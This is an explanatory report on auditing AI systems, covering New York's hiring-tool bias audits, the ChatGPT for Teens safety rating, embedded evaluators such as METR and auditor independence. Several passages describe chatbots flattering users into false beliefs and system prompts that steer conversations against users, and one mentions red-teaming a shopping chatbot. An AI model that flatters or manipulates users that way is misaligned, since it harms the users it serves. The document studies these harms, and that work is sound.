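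For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, who are all men. The audit would report equal rates for men and women, a ratio of 1, even though no woman would get an interview.

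Auditors often have poor access to the systems they evaluate. Most employers lease their tools from another company, and *Null Compliance* (described below) notes that neither the employers nor their auditors can usually examine the training data or the tools' inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

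Applicants may also leave out their sex or race. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose that 20 more women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would report 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

Few applicants are likely to read the result. The city keeps no public register, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

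An employer that ignores the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Publishing a bad ratio could cost the employer far more, because it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. The employer can also decide that the law does not apply. A tool generally falls outside the law if the employer gives its score no more weight than other criteria and doesn't use the score to overrule people's decisions.

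For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law or did not use such a tool. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse results kept them private.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies; the state comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective" in its audit.

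The city may now enforce the law better. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce its laws more aggressively under a new commissioner with more money and staff. More inspections would probably produce more published audits, but a tool with a ratio of 0.5 would still be lawful under Local Law 144.

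### Why isolated prompts miss harm to users

Auditors often test a chatbot by sending it a list of prompts from a new account and scoring each answer. To look for bias, they might change only the name or dialect in a prompt and compare the answers. These tests are good at detecting slurs and crude differences in treatment but bad at detecting harm that develops over months.

Cha (2026) explains in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that many chatbots now adapt to what a user has told them before. A tester with a fresh account therefore sees a different product from the one someone has been confiding in for months.

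Cha also objects to averaging harm across broad groups such as women or Black users, because two people in the same group can react to the same answer very differently. One person's view can also change over time. A user might enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from her own culture, then later feel that it is stereotyping her. Auditors who asked her only once would miss the change.

A company might respond by personalising the chatbot further, so it learns what upsets each user. Cha argues that this would put most of the work on people whose views differ from the chatbot's defaults. They would see more bad answers, spend more time correcting them, and have to reveal more about themselves to make the corrections last.

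Cha instead proposes letting users flag a harmful answer during a conversation and explain why if they wish. Users could also see how people with similar experiences had described a problem, then adopt, change or reject that description. Cha reports no experiment and acknowledges that companies could ignore the flags and that people could misuse them.

Cha's proposal also deals only with harm that users notice and feel bad about, which is a gap when the harm comes from flattery. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people who had come to believe something false gave better ratings than average. A flag button would probably collect many complaints about stereotyping and very few about a chatbot that tells people they are right.

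### Tests that could catch it

A better test would last for weeks, with a tester, or an AI model playing a user, talking to the chatbot every day from the same account with the chatbot's memory switched on. This would show whether the chatbot becomes more flattering or drops its warnings as it learns about the user. It would not show whether a person becomes lonelier, because a simulated user has no real relationships.

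AI can also help human testers find faults, but it may make them less independent. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to try to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, with and without AI assistance. Their success rate was 4.0% without assistance and 14.2% with it. But they often accepted the assistant's judgement of what counted as a failure, and submitted its draft reports with few changes. A tester who relies on an assistant that cannot recognise flattery may miss it too.

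An auditor needs to study users to learn how a chatbot affects people. Members of a user panel could share their chats and regularly answer questions about their sleep, friendships and mood. Ideally, the auditor would randomly assign them to different versions of the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the extra appeal of a warm chatbot shrank over twenty sessions but people's attachment did not, so a one-afternoon test would have been misleading.

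Detecting rare harms requires far more conversations than a panel can supply. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, an auditor who read 1,000 typical conversations would have a 46% chance of seeing no such case. The auditor would need to read about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The company already has its users' conversations. An auditor could write a question about them, have the company run it across its logs with a tool such as Anthropic's Clio, and receive only totals, without reading anyone's private messages. She would have to trust the company's count, but she could check it by planting conversations of her own and seeing whether the system found them.

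An auditor would also need the system prompt, because a deployer can use it to make an otherwise careful model act against its users' interests. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. Almost every product had at least one instruction that protected users, but about 40% also had one that worked against them. One such instruction told the chatbot to steer conversations in new directions and never to end with its answer.

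The 40% is only a rough guide to the whole market, since the sample was limited to prompts that somebody had disclosed or extracted. Lin and colleagues propose that companies confidentially submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would publish whether a product had passed but not the prompt itself, which would protect trade secrets and make attacks harder. Companies can change a prompt in minutes, and a product's certificate would have to lapse each time they did.

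### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

When a company launches a new feature, outsiders can compare the product before and after. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, and the institute reported the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute is part of Common Sense Media, the children's group that had worked with OpenAI on the Californian ballot measure.

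Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts should lead the chatbot to offer a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what the answers contained:

| Share of answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
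| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", partly because the chatbot missed more than one in four of these referrals. But it had already missed 23% before the launch, and the increase to 26% is a difference of about six prompts, which could easily be chance. An answer that only urged a girl to tell her mother also counted as a miss. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, especially for depression, where the share dropped from 63% to 3%, although the share rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol problems.

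The institute acknowledges that the study cannot show that the teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. It also did not measure how closely its testers agreed.

Some of the most useful findings came from testing the product as a teenager would use it. OpenAI had promised reminders to take a break, but the testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. When they split almost 400 prompts between several chats over three hours, they saw none. An auditor who tested the reminder in one long chat might have concluded that it worked.

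The tests of parental alerts show why outsiders need more access. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. These conversations triggered no alerts, while weeks of testing on older accounts triggered four. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

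OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and updated a help page to explain this. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion. OpenAI could use its logs to determine whether its system missed the danger or detected it but sent no alert, but the testers could see only that no alert had arrived.

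ChatGPT was rated "Unacceptable Risk" because the institute requires a product to detect each severe danger in at least 95% of the relevant prompts, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five dangers. It generally refused to provide methods of self-harm, and in these tests it did not directly facilitate suicide or eating disorders, though a parent who sees only the rating could easily assume otherwise.

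OpenAI disputes the findings and says the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Common Sense Media discloses that the institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, though the institute has full editorial control. The OpenAI Foundation's money did not buy a good rating, but Anthropic's funding could raise suspicion of bias against OpenAI, so it helps that the institute published its methods and figures.

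### Auditing effects on society

An audit needs something definite to check. At the societal layer, an auditor can often check what a company does but not how much of a change in society it caused:

| Effect | What an auditor could check | What an audit could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Meter readings and the method behind a company's figures | The exact share of a household's higher bill that one company caused |
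| Sameness of ideas | How varied a model's answers are, compared with people's answers to the same requests | Whether a whole culture has become more uniform |
| Trust in the news | Errors in answers about current events, and how many readers a chatbot sends to publishers | How much trust one chatbot has destroyed |
| Jobs | Which tasks customers give to the AI | Whether a particular translator would have kept her job without it |

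An auditor could also check whether a company had looked for these effects, who did the work, and whether managers acted on the findings. The remaining questions are for statisticians who follow many people and companies over time, because an auditor could only guess at the answers.

### What today's outside checks cover

The Digital Services Act requires very large online services to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and to publish the report, although they can remove confidential material. An auditor who finds a problem recommends a remedy, and the company must either adopt it or explain why not. The auditor's findings therefore have more force than in New York, where a company doesn't have to respond to a bad ratio.

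But the company chooses its own auditor, and the duty to reduce "systemic risks" sets no clear standard for passing the audit. X left Grok out of its risk assessments despite these rules.

The leading developers have recently let some evaluators work much more closely with their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

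METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In October, it reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR tentatively agreed about the risk but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Neither review was about flattery, dependence or fraud against strangers.

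OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Because the scope is agreed, OpenAI has a say in which questions the assessors investigate.

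Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the American government, in September 2026. They have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before knowing exactly what those standards require.

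| Outside check | Subject | Harm to users or society |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Misalignment and AI-assisted research, in METR's recent reviews | Not the subject of those reviews |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | Only if the agreement includes it |
| Auditors under the accord | Not settled, with standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Undecided |
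| Digital Services Act audits | A service's compliance, including its risk assessment | Yes, though for ChatGPT clearly only the search function |
| Adam's Law audits, starting by 2029 | Companion chatbots' safeguards for children | Yes, for children |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | The product that teenagers use | Yes, for teenagers |

The evaluators with the best access have so far focused on catastrophic risks, while those who study everyday harm mostly work from outside the companies. This is partly because an outsider can test how ChatGPT talks to a teenager by opening an account, but can test Anthropic's unreleased models only if the company grants access. Still, a company that already gives METR this kind of access could let a child psychiatrist query its usage data under similar terms.

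### Access, legal protection and incident reports

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to let independent researchers test products before release, and to share data and the results of its internal safety tests. In Europe, approved researchers can already demand data from very large online services to study systemic risks. The Commission's fine against X shows that companies might obstruct this research and can be fined for it. The right to demand data doesn't cover small companion apps, so researchers who study them have to rely on users who donate their chats.

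Researchers also need legal protection, because good tests can look like misuse. The institute's adult testers registered as children to find out how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old. A company could treat the false ages as a breach of its terms and close the accounts. A tester can use her own photograph to check whether a generator will make sexual deepfakes of adults, but testing whether it will make them of children is illegal unless the state authorises it.

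A safe harbour could protect people who test in good faith from punishment, as long as they use only their own data or that of consenting adults, report dangerous faults privately first, and do no more than they need to prove the fault. A company could promise this protection itself, but a law would be stronger because the company can withdraw its promise after an embarrassing report.

The New York employers have a different problem, since their own audits can be used against them in court. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal safe harbour covers audits made under a local law. A safe harbour for the published figures might persuade more employers to disclose them, but if it also shielded employers from liability for the discrimination, rejected applicants would lose more than they gained. A narrower rule could stop courts from treating the audit as an admission but still let applicants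 prove their case in other ways.

Because some harm will escape every test, Percy and d'Avila Garcez want continuous monitoring after release, partly by official bodies with secure funding and partly by volunteers. They think incident reporting, licensing and independent safety bodies should play a larger part than audits of the companies that build on someone else's model.

Incident reports can show a pattern that no single victim could see. If forty parents report that a chatbot discouraged their children from asking for help, a regulator can ask the company for its logs. Companies should also have to supply their number of users, because forty reports is a much higher rate for a product with 10,000 users than for one with 100 million.

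The reporting duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act cover mainly severe events. When a boy gradually stops seeing his friends, there is no single incident to report. Reporting forms could allow for this by including fields for how long a problem has lasted and how it has changed, as well as its date.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

A company that hires its own auditor can keep looking until it finds a lenient one. Suppose each auditor has a 50% chance of passing a faulty product. A company that commissions five independent audits then has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can publish only the best result. Gerchick and colleagues describe a similar danger, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that give the most flattering result.

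A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor and paying the fee from a levy on the industry. More cheaply, it could make companies register every audit before it starts, so they could not quietly abandon an unfavourable one. Neither would help much if the standard was weak. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of the tools covered. The audits there also leave out disability, age and pregnancy.

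Auditors have also criticised the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to help employers comply, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) they report problems with the data, the groups covered and the measures of bias. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an auditor should first examine how a company manages its system and assesses the risks, because the ratios alone are not rigorous enough. Auditing firms would earn more from broader audits, but independent researchers have criticised the same measures.

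A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. Early news coverage said the New York law required companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", which no audit under the law could prove. The Youth AI Safety Institute fears that ChatGPT for Teens will similarly give parents false confidence in protections that often fail. An audit report should therefore state prominently what the auditor did not test. The institute lists voice conversations, image generation and group chats as untested, so a parent whose son mainly talks to ChatGPT aloud knows she can learn little from the rating about the way he uses it.

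Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive of audits in a standard format, with old versions preserved. Regulators could use it to see which auditors never fail anyone, then repeat some of those auditors' work. A sample would be enough, since the state comptroller needed to check only 32 companies to show how much New York City had missed.
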